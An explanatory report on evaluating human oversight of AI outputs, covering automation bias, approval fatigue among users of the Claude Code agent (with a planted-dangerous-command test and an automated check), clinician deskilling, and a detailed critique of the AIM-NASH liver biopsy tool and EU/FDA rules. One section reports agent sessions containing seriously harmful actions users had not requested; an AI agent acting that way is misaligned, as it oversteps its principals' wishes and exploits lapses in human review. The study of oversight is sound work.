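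Showing users the AI's confidence has had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis list showing the AI's uncertainty among the measures that had no effect on appropriate reliance. However, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) report a benefit in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average judgement of three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

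This trial can't show whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light helped. The traffic light may also work better on planted errors than on real ones. Other models can often spot a mistake a researcher has inserted, but the light may be green if all the models make the same mistake.

Letting people decide when to see advice doesn't stop them from following wrong advice either. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, participants who asked for advice were more likely to follow it than those who saw it automatically, whether it was right or wrong. Presumably they asked because they were unsure, so they were in a poor position to judge the advice.

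### How often people approve an agent's actions

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, a widely used AI agent that writes software, approved 97% of its requests to run a command or take a similar action. This rate alone doesn't show that they were careless, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. The rate also leaves out actions that never reached a person, and 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission requests.

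The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. Plans are longer and less frequent than single commands, and easier to have an opinion about, so people may review them more actively. Users may also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

Planting an error gives better evidence of how well people review. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent for a coding task, and replaced the text of one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue". This test resembles real use more closely than a trial with errors in half of the cases, because each tester saw only one planted command among many ordinary ones.

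But the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so developers protecting their own files might do better. Anthropic also published the figures to support a product change that replaces most human approvals with an automated check. The check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, a sensitivity of 89%. A company would also need to know how often it blocks harmless commands.

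Anthropic also found a difference in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Anthropic didn't randomly assign users to either mode, so differences in their tasks could explain part of this gap.

### Whether people lose the skill to override

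A person who relies on a model for long enough may become worse at working without it, and so less able to notice its mistakes. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect by comparing colonoscopies done without AI before and after several medical centres began using AI to find adenomas, growths in the colon that can turn into cancer. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), according to HMP Global Learning Network.

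As in any before-and-after comparison, something else may have caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), urged caution for this reason. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the patients examined without AI after it became available may have differed in other ways. A study by Okumura and colleagues offers evidence in the other direction, and an editorial on it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls its results a reassuring signal about AI-assisted colonoscopy.

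Loss of skill would also distort measurements of the team's performance. Suppose doctors using AI consistently find adenomas in 30% of colonoscopies (an invented figure). If their rate without AI falls from 28.4% to 22.4%, the apparent benefit of AI grows from 1.6 points to 7.6, even though no patient is better off. An evaluator who compares a team with unaided people therefore needs to know how well those people performed before they started using the model.

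## A complete case: the AIM-NASH liver biopsy tool

The AIM-NASH model grades liver biopsies in drug trials, and a pathologist accepts or rejects each grade. Its developer, PathAI, took it through a full evaluation with two regulators. An EMA committee adopted a favourable opinion in February 2025, and the FDA (2025) announced in December that it had qualified AIM-NASH as its first AI drug development tool. According to PathAI (2025), drug developers can now rely on the tool for the qualified purpose in FDA submissions without resubmitting the evidence for it.

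The biopsies come from people with metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH), a severe fatty liver disease that can lead to cirrhosis, liver cancer and death. Doctors called it NASH until 2023, and PathAI has since renamed the tool AIM-MASH AI Assist. Pathologists grade four features of each biopsy:

| Feature | What it is | Grades |
|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | Fat in the liver | 0 to 3 |
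| Lobular inflammation | Clusters of inflammatory cells | 0 to 3 |
| Hepatocellular ballooning | Swollen, damaged liver cells | 0 to 2 |
| Fibrosis | Scarring | 0 to 4 (4 is cirrhosis) |

Trials typically admit patients whose first three grades add up to at least 4, with at least 1 for each, and whose fibrosis is stage 2 or 3 (F2 or F3). Patients count as responders if a later biopsy shows no ballooning and little or no inflammation, or if their fibrosis has improved by one stage, as long as the rest of the disease has not got worse. A single grade can therefore determine whether a patient enters a trial and whether the drug seems to have worked.

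Pathologists often differ by a grade, so trials commonly have several of them read each biopsy. AIM-NASH is meant to let trials rely on one pathologist instead. EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) defines the context of use as helping "a single central pathologist" to grade biopsies, both for admitting patients to phase 2 and phase 3 trials and for measuring the results. PathAI had proposed only "the pathologist" in its *Follow-up Qualification List of Issues Response* (2023). The EMA's wording is better because it specifies how many pathologists read each biopsy with the tool.

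### What the pathologist may change

The pathologist first checks that the sample is good enough to grade and looks for signs of other diseases. The screen shows the model's four grades, with optional coloured overlays that mark where the model detected each feature. This is an output-first design, but it limits when the pathologist can overrule the model. If the pathologist's own grade is within one of the model's, the model's grade stands, and the pathologist can only record the disagreement. If the grades differ by two or more, a second pathologist reviews the grade and the two pathologists try to agree. In the rare cases where they can't, the first pathologist's grade is final.

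Pulaski, Harrison and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical validation of an AI-based pathology tool*, explain that the restriction is meant to standardise grading and reduce individual bias. (PathAI and four drug companies funded the study and helped to design it.) But it leaves the pathologist with less control than the phrase "accepting or rejecting" suggests. Suppose a patient begins a trial at F3, and at the end the pathologist sees F2 but the model still outputs F3. The F3 stands, so the patient doesn't count as having improved. Ballooning has only three grades, so a model grade of 1 can never be two grades away from the pathologist's, and the pathologist can't overrule it, though they can still reject the sample.

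In the FDA's terms, the model's influence on each grade is therefore high, even though a person signs off every case.

### The panel, the unaided readers and the margin

PathAI tested the whole arrangement on 1,501 stored biopsies from three drug trials, some taken before treatment and some after. Five experts provided the reference standard, working as two panels. Each panel had two pathologists of its own, and the fifth expert was the tiebreaker for both, without knowing what the first two had answered. If the tiebreaker disagreed with both, the three discussed the case.

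Eight pathologists also graded biopsies without the model, and at least three of them read each biopsy. Six pathologists used the model, and each biopsy received one final assisted reading. All the results below measure agreement with human judgement, because nobody checked the grades against what later happened to the patients.

PathAI chose the panel members partly because they had already worked on the disease for the company. If that work included labelling the model's training data, the comparison would favour the model, as in the earlier obstetrician example. The model learned to grade from ten pathologists in PathAI's network. During training it estimated how far each of them tended to grade high or low, and it leaves out those tendencies when it grades new biopsies. This should make it behave more like an average of the ten than like any one of them.

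The company had to show that assisted pathologists agreed with the panel about as well as unaided ones, with a non-inferiority margin of 0.1 in linearly weighted kappa. It justified this margin by arguing that the usual verbal labels for kappa, such as "moderate" and "strong", each cover a range of 0.2, so 0.1 is half that range. It also argued that when three experts graded an earlier set of biopsies, the kappas for the three pairs of experts differed by 0.08 to 0.18, depending on the feature. The EMA accepted both arguments.

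Neither argument is clinical. The labels are arbitrary, and the spread of 0.08 for inflammation would support a smaller margin for that feature. A loss of 0.1 would also matter more for inflammation, where it would remove about a third of the unaided readers' agreement beyond chance, than for fibrosis, where it would remove less than a sixth. A clinical justification would have started from the effect on trials, such as how many more patients a trial would need if agreement fell by 0.1.

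### What the pathologist's review added

These are the kappas with the panel:

| Feature | Unaided pathologists | Assisted pathologists | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.674 | 0.677 | 0.675 |
| Lobular inflammation | 0.297 | 0.419 | 0.416 |
| Ballooning | 0.414 | 0.563 | 0.562 |
| Fibrosis | 0.645 | 0.653 | 0.636 |

Assisted pathologists were non-inferior to unaided ones on all four features, and superior on inflammation and ballooning, which people find hardest to grade. For steatosis and fibrosis, the 95% confidence intervals for the difference went no lower than −0.026, so even a margin of 0.03 would have shown non-inferiority. Non-inferiority also held when PathAI filled in the missing grades in the way least favourable to the tool.

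The benefit for ballooning is better established than the benefit for inflammation. In an earlier study of 607 biopsies, PathAI compared the model alone with unaided readers. The model's advantage on ballooning was 0.168, similar to the 0.148 in the table. On inflammation, the model's kappa was 0.412, almost the same as in the larger study, but the unaided readers' kappa was 0.402, compared with 0.297 in the larger study. The model's advantage on inflammation therefore appeared in the larger study only because the unaided readers agreed less with the panel. PathAI attributed this to the larger and more varied set of biopsies, and the EMA accepted the explanation.

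The last two columns of the table are nearly identical. Having a pathologist review the grades added between 0.001 and 0.003 to the kappa for three features and 0.017 for fibrosis. These gains were small mostly because of the restriction on changes. Disagreements of two grades occurred in only 0.27% of cases for steatosis and 1.83% for fibrosis, so the reviewers could have changed roughly 4 steatosis grades and 26 fibrosis grades in the entire study. Large disagreements were most common for fibrosis, which also had the largest gain, as we would expect if reviewers corrected a few serious errors. But the assisted pathologists declined to grade some biopsies that the model had graded, so the two fibrosis figures don't cover exactly the same cases.

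One-grade disagreements were much more common, at 15% to 22% of cases depending on the feature, and in those cases the model's grade stood. The study therefore can't show whether pathologists are good at correcting this model, because they mostly weren't allowed to. PathAI could find out by checking whether the panel agreed with the model or the pathologist in these cases. Letting pathologists change more grades would probably reduce agreement with the panel on inflammation and ballooning, where unaided pathologists did worse than the model. It might increase agreement on steatosis and fibrosis, where they did about as well as the model and may have made different mistakes.

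Kappa also doesn't measure how well pathologists reject bad samples and notice other diseases, because it covers only biopsies that received a grade. Assisted pathologists found up to 4% of the biopsies impossible to grade, while the model failed to grade only seven, all because of blurry images. This part of the review may still be valuable, since PathAI and the EMA both cite the pathologist's involvement as protection against samples unlike those the model learned from.

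### Why assisted pathologists agree with each other

More than one assisted pathologist graded a subset of 79 biopsies (74 for fibrosis). The table gives the range of weighted kappas between pairs of pathologists:

| Feature | Unaided pairs | Assisted pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.503 to 0.734 | 0.958 to 1 |
| Lobular inflammation | −0.047 to 0.466 | 1 |
| Ballooning | 0.281 to 0.448 | 0.973 to 1 |
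| Fibrosis | 0.091 to 0.735 | 0.906 to 1 |

One possible explanation is that the model removes noise, so pathologists who used to disagree at random now see the same thing. Another is that they are all repeating the model's output. The workflow's rules make the second at least partly true. If each reviewer leaves at least 98% of the model's grades unchanged, any two of them will give the same grade at least 96% of the time, whatever they think of the biopsy.

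Agreement with the panel helps distinguish the two explanations. If assisted pathologists agreed with each other because they were all grading more accurately, they should also have moved closer to the panel. They hardly did so on steatosis and fibrosis. Their fibrosis stages differed from the panel's in 497 of 1,429 biopsies (35%), and a second assisted pathologist would have repeated nearly all of those differences.

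Assisted pathologists did agree more closely with the panel on inflammation and ballooning, so the model seems to remove some noise from those grades. The next comparison shows that a trial would gain about as much by combining the grades of several unaided readers.

Consistency is useful in a trial even without greater accuracy. A drug's effect shows up as a change between two biopsies from the same person, and random errors in grading either one can hide it. If the model grades both a little too high, the error largely cancels out, but it won't if the model is more likely to err at some stages than at others. And when one model grades every biopsy in a trial, there is no independent second reading to reveal a shared error.

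PathAI (2025) calls the model "100% repeatable", which is true when it runs repeatedly on the same image. When technicians scanned the same slide again on different days, the model gave the same grade 93% to 96% of the time. With scans from three different laboratories, it did so 85% to 91% of the time. It was still much more consistent than pairs of unaided pathologists, who gave the same grade 45% to 70% of the time.

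### A substitute for several experts

The main comparison was with individual unaided pathologists, but the tool replaces a panel. The EMA raised this problem itself and considered the comparison with individuals less relevant. PathAI responded with a further analysis. It took the median grade from at least three unaided readers, treated them as a second panel, and measured how well this panel agreed with the first. The last column below shows the result, rounded like the others:

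| Feature | One unaided pathologist | One assisted pathologist | Panel of unaided pathologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Lobular inflammation | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Ballooning | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Fibrosis | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

(For the panel comparison, PathAI used a median instead of a discussion when all three reference experts differed. This hardly changed the assisted pathologists' results.)

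On inflammation and ballooning, a pathologist using the model agreed with the reference panel about as well as a second panel did. On steatosis and fibrosis, a pathologist using the model did no better than a pathologist working alone, and worse than a second panel. Pulaski and colleagues report that the tool was non-inferior on all four features and conclude that it could replace the panel.

The choice of margin matters because one unaided pathologist also falls within 0.1 of the second panel on steatosis and fibrosis, with a shortfall of about 0.07 or 0.08. If that shortfall is acceptable, a trial could replace its panel with one unaided pathologist for those two features and would not need a model. The tool is also close to the limit on fibrosis. Pulaski and colleagues give the difference as −0.09, although the kappas they report differ by only 0.07.

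The FDA's stated basis for its decision is that assisted pathologists' agreement with expert consensus was similar to that of individual pathologists, and the evidence supports this. PathAI's advertising claim that the tool is "as accurate as a consensus of pathologists" is stronger, and for steatosis and fibrosis it holds only if we accept the margin.

The EMA also noticed that published kappas between pathologists were higher than PathAI's, at 0.75 to 0.84 for fibrosis in two well-known studies. The choice of weights may explain part of the gap. When two panels in another study graded the same 100 biopsies, their kappa for fibrosis was 0.82 with quadratic weights and 0.71 with linear ones. PathAI at first told the EMA the first two studies had used linear weights, as its own did. It corrected this to quadratic weights in its second *Follow-up Qualification List of Issues Response* (2024),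 but the EMA's opinion, adopted a year later, still contains the original claim.

### Which way the errors go

Kappa measures how far apart two sets of grades are, but not which set is higher. The EMA therefore asked for results by stage, and PathAI supplied the full table for fibrosis. Each row shows how assisted pathologists staged the biopsies that the panel had put at one stage:

| Panel | Assisted: F0 | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | Total |
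|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F0 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| F1 | 34 | 59 | 62 | 15 | 0 | 170 |
| F2 | 8 | 70 | 177 | 128 | 1 | 384 |
| F3 | 0 | 6 | 55 | 444 | 54 | 559 |
| F4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 61 | 242 | 304 |
| Total | 52 | 136 | 296 | 648 | 297 | 1,429 |

Assisted pathologists recognised 59 of the 170 F1 biopsies (34.7%), while unaided pathologists recognised 60.0%. Yet overall agreement on whether a biopsy was F1 rose from 83.7% to 86.8% with assistance, because most biopsies were not F1 and assisted pathologists less often assigned F1 to biopsies the panel had staged differently. An evaluator who looked only at overall agreement would have concluded that the tool improved the grading of F1.

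For admission to a trial, the important question is whether a biopsy falls in the F2–F3 range. Assisted pathologists put 804 of the panel's 943 F2 and F3 biopsies in that range (85%), 9.3 percentage points more than unaided pathologists did. But they also put 140 of the other 486 biopsies there, so they correctly excluded 71%, 8.6 points less than unaided pathologists did. Of those 140 biopsies, the panel had judged 78 too mild and 62 cirrhotic.

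PathAI replied that the tool finds almost the same number of eligible biopsies as the panel, 944 against 943. The totals are this close only because the tool added about as many biopsies (140) as it left out (139). PathAI acknowledged that the tool might admit different patients to a trial, and looked at whether this would change the trial's results. It compared how many of 353 patients improved by at least one stage between biopsies taken before and after treatment. According to the EMA, assisted and unaided pathologists both tended to find somewhat more improvement than the panel did, and differed little from each other.

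This is only partly reassuring. In one of the two trials, which contributed 129 of the patients, nearly all had cirrhosis at the start, so it gives almost no evidence about improvement from F2 to F1. The table is most concerning for that change, because assisted pathologists staged 77 of the 170 F1 biopsies (45%) as F2 or F3. A patient whose fibrosis improved from F2 to F1 could easily appear not to have improved.

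PathAI also argued that positive and negative agreement are hard to interpret when the reference standard is imperfect, and that overall agreement and kappa should be the main measures. Positive and negative agreement are indeed not true sensitivity and specificity, but kappa relies on the same imperfect panel, so this is no reason to prefer it. PathAI added that individual pathologists are also biased in one direction or the other. But their biases differ in direction, so their errors partly cancel out when a trial uses several pathologists, while a single model's errors don't.

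### Too few mild cases

Only 0.9% of the biopsies in the clinical validation had no fibrosis, and 0.8% had no inflammation. Mild fibrosis was also rare in the training data. When PathAI grouped F0 and F1 together against all other stages, assisted pathologists had a kappa of 0.497 with the panel and unaided pathologists had 0.539. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.129 to 0.036, which extends below −0.1, so the comparison did not meet the margin of 0.1. This was a secondary analysis with only 182 mild cases, and the interval is also compatible with assisted pathologists agreeing slightly more with the panel than unaided ones.

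PathAI replied that the biopsies reflect the patients who enter these trials, that it had given rare grades extra weight in training, and that it had not designed the study to test each grade separately. It also promised to collect more mild cases once the tool is in use. The EMA accepted most of this, but pointed out that the company could have included more biopsies from people who had failed trial screening.

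Mild cases may also become more common at the end of a trial, because if the drug works well, many of the final biopsies will show little disease. The evidence on the tool's grading is thinnest for such biopsies, so a company testing a very effective drug would have good reason to have a panel check a sample of its final biopsies.

### From grades to trial results

PathAI also applied the model to biopsies from completed trials to see whether the conclusions would change. In a phase 2 trial of the drug resmetirom, the model's scores showed that 26% of treated patients and 7% of those on placebo no longer had active MASH and had no worsening of fibrosis. The central pathologist's scores gave 25% and 6%, and all the readers' scores showed a significant benefit. In a trial of pegbelfermin, the model's scores showed a significant effect, but the central pathologist's did not. For semaglutide,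 the model's scores showed smaller effects at the lower doses than the pathologists' did, which made the dose-response relationship clearer.

The EMA found these results reassuring because the changes went in both directions, which suggests that the model has no general tendency to favour a drug. But a newly significant result could reflect either a real effect that noise had hidden or an error by the model, and we can't tell which from the pegbelfermin trial alone. PathAI also ran these analyses without pathologist review, so they test the model alone, not the arrangement that the regulators qualified.

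In a trial, the model effectively grades most of the biopsies, while two people grade those on which the pathologist strongly disagrees with it. The EMA advises drug companies to also test whether the drug's apparent effect depends on which method produced the grades for those biopsies.

*AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials* reports that the model's continuous scores, which are finer than the whole grades a pathologist reviews, predicted how long patients with F3 or F4 fibrosis survived without their disease progressing. This is evidence that the model measures something that matters to patients. A company could test whether an assisted pathologist can replace a panel by grading old biopsies both ways and comparing how well each set of grades predicts who later develops cirrhosis.

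## Justifying the evaluation method and keeping it valid in use

The AIM-NASH tool passed its fibrosis comparison with a panel because PathAI had set the margin at 0.1. With a margin of 0.05, it would have failed on the same grades. The Drug A result also depends on such choices. The company can report a success by comparing the team's accuracy with the unaided physician's (83.3% against 80.0%), or a setback by comparing the team's sensitivity with the model's (86% against 90%). It could also report a kappa of 0.83 between the final decisions and the ratings the physician had already seen.

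Choosing the method after seeing the results makes a false success more likely. Suppose an arrangement with no benefit has a 5% chance of passing any one test, and the company can pick from six independent tests. The arrangement will pass at least one 1 − 0.95⁶ = 26% of the time. Measures calculated from the same cases are related, so the real figure would be lower, but a reader who sees only the measure that passed can't correct for the others.

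### Writing the rationale

A rationale is most useful if the company writes and dates it before anyone opens the test data. It should cover five matters, roughly in this order, because each choice limits the next:

1. State the decision and the cost of each kind of error. A rough exchange rate between the errors is better than none, since every metric implies one anyway.
2. Choose the reference standard, the comparator and the human condition. For the human condition, the six questions about the person's part given earlier serve as a checklist.
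3. Fix the metric, the threshold for success and the number of cases.
4. Name the alternatives and explain why they lost. A regulator can then see whether the company considered the obvious objection.
5. List what the study can't show.

The company has already seen the results for its 1,000 invented participants, so it can't use them to confirm a method it chooses now. It can treat them as a pilot and write a rationale for a second study on new cases. A short version might read:

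> This study tests whether the physician's review reduces the number of reactions that happen at home. The primary measure is the team's sensitivity, because a missed reaction may kill, while a false alarm means a night in hospital. The reference standard is any reaction that staff recorded during 24 hours of inpatient observation. The comparator is the model alone, because the company describes the physician as a safeguard against the model's errors. At least ten physicians like those in the planned trial will judge stored cases at the trial's normal pace, recording a provisional decision before they see the model's rating and a final decision afterwards. The review succeeds if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference in sensitivity is above zero and the interval for specificity excludes a loss of more than five points. The study needs at least 500 reactions for an 80% chance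 of detecting a true gain of five points in sensitivity. The company rejected accuracy as the primary measure because it gives both errors the same weight, and agreement between physician and model because both may wrongly clear the same participant. It rejected the unaided physician as the main comparator because a gain over that physician would show that the model helps, but not whether the review does. It will report all three as secondary results. The study cannot show how participants fare at home, how physicians decide when a real participant is waiting, or how a later version of the model would perform.

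The figure of 500 comes from the sample-size formula given earlier, using the pilot's 16% disagreement between team and model. It is a minimum because the formula doesn't include differences between physicians. At the pilot's reaction rate, collecting 500 reactions would take 10,000 participants, and few drug programmes have that many. A company that can't collect 500 reactions may still have a good trial design, but it shouldn't claim that its physicians make the model safer.

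For other designs, the suitable method and the likely mistake differ:

| Design | Suitable method | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Output first | Show the output in a random half of cases and compare final decisions with outcomes | Treating agreement with the output as independent confirmation |
| Human first | Compare the first answer, the output and the final answer with the outcome of the same case | Assuming that people take full care over a first answer they can revise |
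| Second reader | Compare the result with that of the current two readers, and count errors in agreed and arbitrated cases separately | Checking only the cases that went to the arbiter |
| Sorting | Run a randomised trial against current practice and follow up the unread cases | Counting unread cases as correct because nobody has reported an error |
| Deferral | Test people on the cases that the rule actually sends them | Using people's average accuracy on all cases |
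| Agent approval | Plant a few harmful requests among many ordinary ones in a test setting, and inspect the final state | Taking a high approval rate as a sign of safety |

### Does a reviewer justify a lighter evaluation?

The FDA matches its demands to the model's risk, which suggests an argument that a company with a reviewer may find attractive:

1. A model with lower risk needs a less demanding evaluation.
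2. Model risk falls when the model has less influence on the decision.
3. A person who reviews every output reduces the model's influence.
4. A model with a reviewer therefore needs a less demanding evaluation.

The draft guidance supports the first two steps. The third depends on the unstated assumption that the reviewer catches the model's errors. The sample measurements for Drug B do not depend on what the camera reported, but a physician who reads the model's rating may be persuaded by it. If the physician accepts nearly every rating, the model has about as much influence as it would have alone.

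There is still a good case for matching evaluation effort to risk. Team studies are expensive and take physicians away from patients. If a company had to do the same work with or without a reviewer, it would have less reason to pay for one. *Stakeholders seek clarity in FDA's AI in regulatory decision-making draft guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that BIO, a biotechnology lobby group, asked the FDA to exempt models with little or no risk from the credibility plan and report, so that the rules don't delay useful models. That seems reasonable for a model whose errors are harmless. The exemption wouldn't cover Drug A even with a perfect reviewer, because the severe consequence would keep the risk at medium, as it does for Drug B.

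The Drug A pilot shows why the premise needs testing. The physician caught 3 of the 5 reactions that the model had missed, but also sent home 45 participants whom the model had flagged, and 5 of them had the reaction. That is one in nine, compared with 2 of the 752 participants whom both the model and the physician's final decision cleared. A reviewer can catch most of the model's dangerous errors and still make the arrangement less safe. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, counts oversight as effective only if it reduces harm, including the risks that human intervention introduces.

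Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, made the best-known case against assuming that human oversight works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't reliably perform the oversight these policies require. Second, the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable without fixing them, and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. Green would put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the oversight works by testing people and the algorithm together, and it would have to track overrides afterwards.

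Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) reply in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that the evidence is mixed. They cite studies in which operators did identify errors by automated systems. They also describe a design in which the model offers a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, and a person decides only when the set contains more than one answer. On some tasks, people were more accurate when they had to choose from such a set. The Dane County experiment also counts against a sweeping form of Green's view, because replacing the judges with the formula would have increased unnecessary demands for bail.

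Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions for effective oversight. The reviewer needs the power to change the result, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions (including the ability to stay attentive), and the intention to reduce the risk. Checking an arrangement against these conditions can reveal weaknesses before anyone runs a study. For example, the AIM-NASH pathologist lacks the power to change a grade that is off by one, and a Drug A physician with two minutes per case would lack enough knowledge of the situation.

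But passing such a check doesn't prove that the review works. The pilot physician had full power to decide, saw the whole file and presumably wanted to protect participants, yet the physician's sensitivity was lower than the model's. So the reply doesn't remove the need for the evidence Green demands, even if he is sometimes too pessimistic about what it will show.

A company can also make the premise less risky by changing the design. Suppose the Drug A physician could add a hospital stay but never cancel one that the model recommends. On the pilot's figures, this rule would catch the model's 45 reactions plus the 3 that only the physician caught, a sensitivity of 96%. Specificity would be 78.9%, against 80.0% for the model alone, because the physician would keep 10 more people in hospital unnecessarily. Ten extra nights to catch three more reactions is a far better trade-off than the original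 design's. Whoever the physician is, the rule can't reduce sensitivity below the model's own. But physicians may behave differently when they can't cancel a recommended stay, and the idea came from looking at the results, so the company would need to test it on new cases.

A company therefore can't use the argument for a lighter evaluation to justify skipping the team study, because that study tests the argument's unstated premise. A company with good team results could reasonably ask for other requirements to be relaxed, such as how much detail it must submit about how it trained the model.

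### What other rules ask

The FDA's request for team evaluation draws on ten principles of good machine learning practice for medical devices, which the agency published with Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator in October 2021. Under the seventh principle, developers should emphasise the performance of the human-AI team where a human is in the loop, and consider whether people can interpret the output. The 2025 draft guidance for drugs repeats part of this wording.

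The EU's AI Act is binding law, unlike the FDA documents, but its requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Most were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as employment and justice, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need third-party assessment, including many medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and national supervision arrangements, which had made compliance harder than expected.

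The amended Article 14 of the Act, which the law firm Osborne Clarke has marked up in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Awareness of this bias is a modest requirement, given that 20 hours of training did little to protect physicians in the trial described earlier.

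The Act arguably requires providers to test whether people can oversee a high-risk system effectively. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider defines in advance, and this testing must ensure that the system meets the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, including those on human oversight in Article 14. But Article 14 doesn't explicitly require anyone to measure how well reviewers perform, and the Act doesn't specify how to test oversight.

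The rule for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, is more concrete. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement where the requirement is disproportionate under the law. Separate verification stops one person from persuading the other, but if both see the system's match first, a wrong match could still mislead them both.

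The Act also contains a version of the reviewer argument. Under Article 6, a system in one of the listed areas is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by having no material influence on decisions. It must also fit one of four descriptions, such as performing a narrow procedural task or preparing for somebody else's assessment, and it must not profile people. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) advises reading these exemptions narrowly.

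The European Commission addressed the role of reviewers in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains that a system can be high-risk even if humans are involved, because the Act requires oversight of high-risk systems rather than exempting systems that have it. BRCC's *When does AI become “high-risk”?* adds that the Commission looks at how people make decisions in practice, including whether they systematically rely on the AI. Reliance data could settle that question. If recruiters followed a hiring model as often as the Drug A physician followed the ratings, in 187 of 245 disagreements, their employer could hardly claim that the model had no material influence.

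Under the EU's July 2025 draft of Annex 22, which covers AI in drug manufacturing, a company that has tested a model less because an operator makes the decision should define the operator's responsibility, monitor the operator's training and performance as it would for any manual process, and keep records. This demands more than the simple argument that a reviewer makes up for less testing, since the operator has to keep performing well. But monitoring begins only once the model is in use, so it can't replace an earlier study of the operator and model together.

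The draft annex would bar generative AI, including large language models, from critical manufacturing tasks. In other tasks, qualified staff would have to check the output, according to GMP Compliance's *What is "Human-in-the-Loop"?* GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* reports that many respondents to the consultation preferred rules based on risk to a ban on particular technologies. The EMA was reconsidering the ban and planned a workshop on the annex for 30 June and 1 July 2026, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*. The software vendor Scilife reports that the EMA's inspectors aimed to deliver a final text in the last quarter of 2026, but that no adoption date had been confirmed. IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026) still described the annex as a draft in October.

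In drug safety monitoring, models may sort reports of suspected side effects. A working group of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) recommends human oversight and a risk-based approach in its report on AI in this field. When a model sorts reports, a company also has to sample the ones the model sets aside.

The FDA received more than 100 comments on its draft, Al-Faruque reports, including requests for more detail on some of these points. PhRMA, which represents drug companies, asked how the FDA would evaluate systems that combine several models or interact with users. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy noted that the draft's examples concern risk to patients, while other passages seem to involve a broader idea of risk, and asked which types of risk a company should assess. Both questions matter when a human is in the loop, because a reviewer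 might protect patients well and still add errors to a trial's data.

### Monitoring after launch

A team study describes particular people using a particular model under particular conditions, all of which can change. For AI in manufacturing, the FDA wants a plan that states the performance measures, how often the company will check them, and what will trigger retesting. Depending on its effect, a change may require the company to repeat parts of the credibility plan and report to the agency. The examples in the FDA's draft guidance involve changes to the model, its data or the manufacturing process. With a human in the loop, the plan should also cover changes in the people and their work.

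Override rates are the easiest thing to monitor. The Drug A physician overrode 5.8% of ratings in the pilot. A fall to 2% in the live trial would be worth investigating, but wouldn't by itself show a problem. Small numbers can also cause false alarms. With 200 participants a month and a steady rate of 5.8%, the company should expect about 5 to 18 overrides a month. It should count overrides in each direction separately, because sending home a flagged participant is much more dangerous than keeping a cleared one in hospital.

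The company can't find errors that the model and the physician share by looking at overrides, so it also needs to audit accepted cases. In the Drug A trial, it can follow up everyone who goes home. Where outcomes are slow or hidden, an expert who hasn't seen the model's output can judge a random sample instead, though this tests the decisions only against human judgement. Such audits need to be large, because if an audit of *n* cases finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, or 1% for 300 cases. To rule out the pilot's rate of 2 reactions among 752 accepted clearances, the company would need more than 1,100 cases without a reaction.

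Records have to last long enough to connect a decision with its outcome. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and providers must keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months. Six months would be too short for breast screening, where a missed cancer may take two years to appear. Under the Act, only remote biometric identification systems must log who checked a result, so companies with other systems should choose to record who reviewed each case and what that person answered first.

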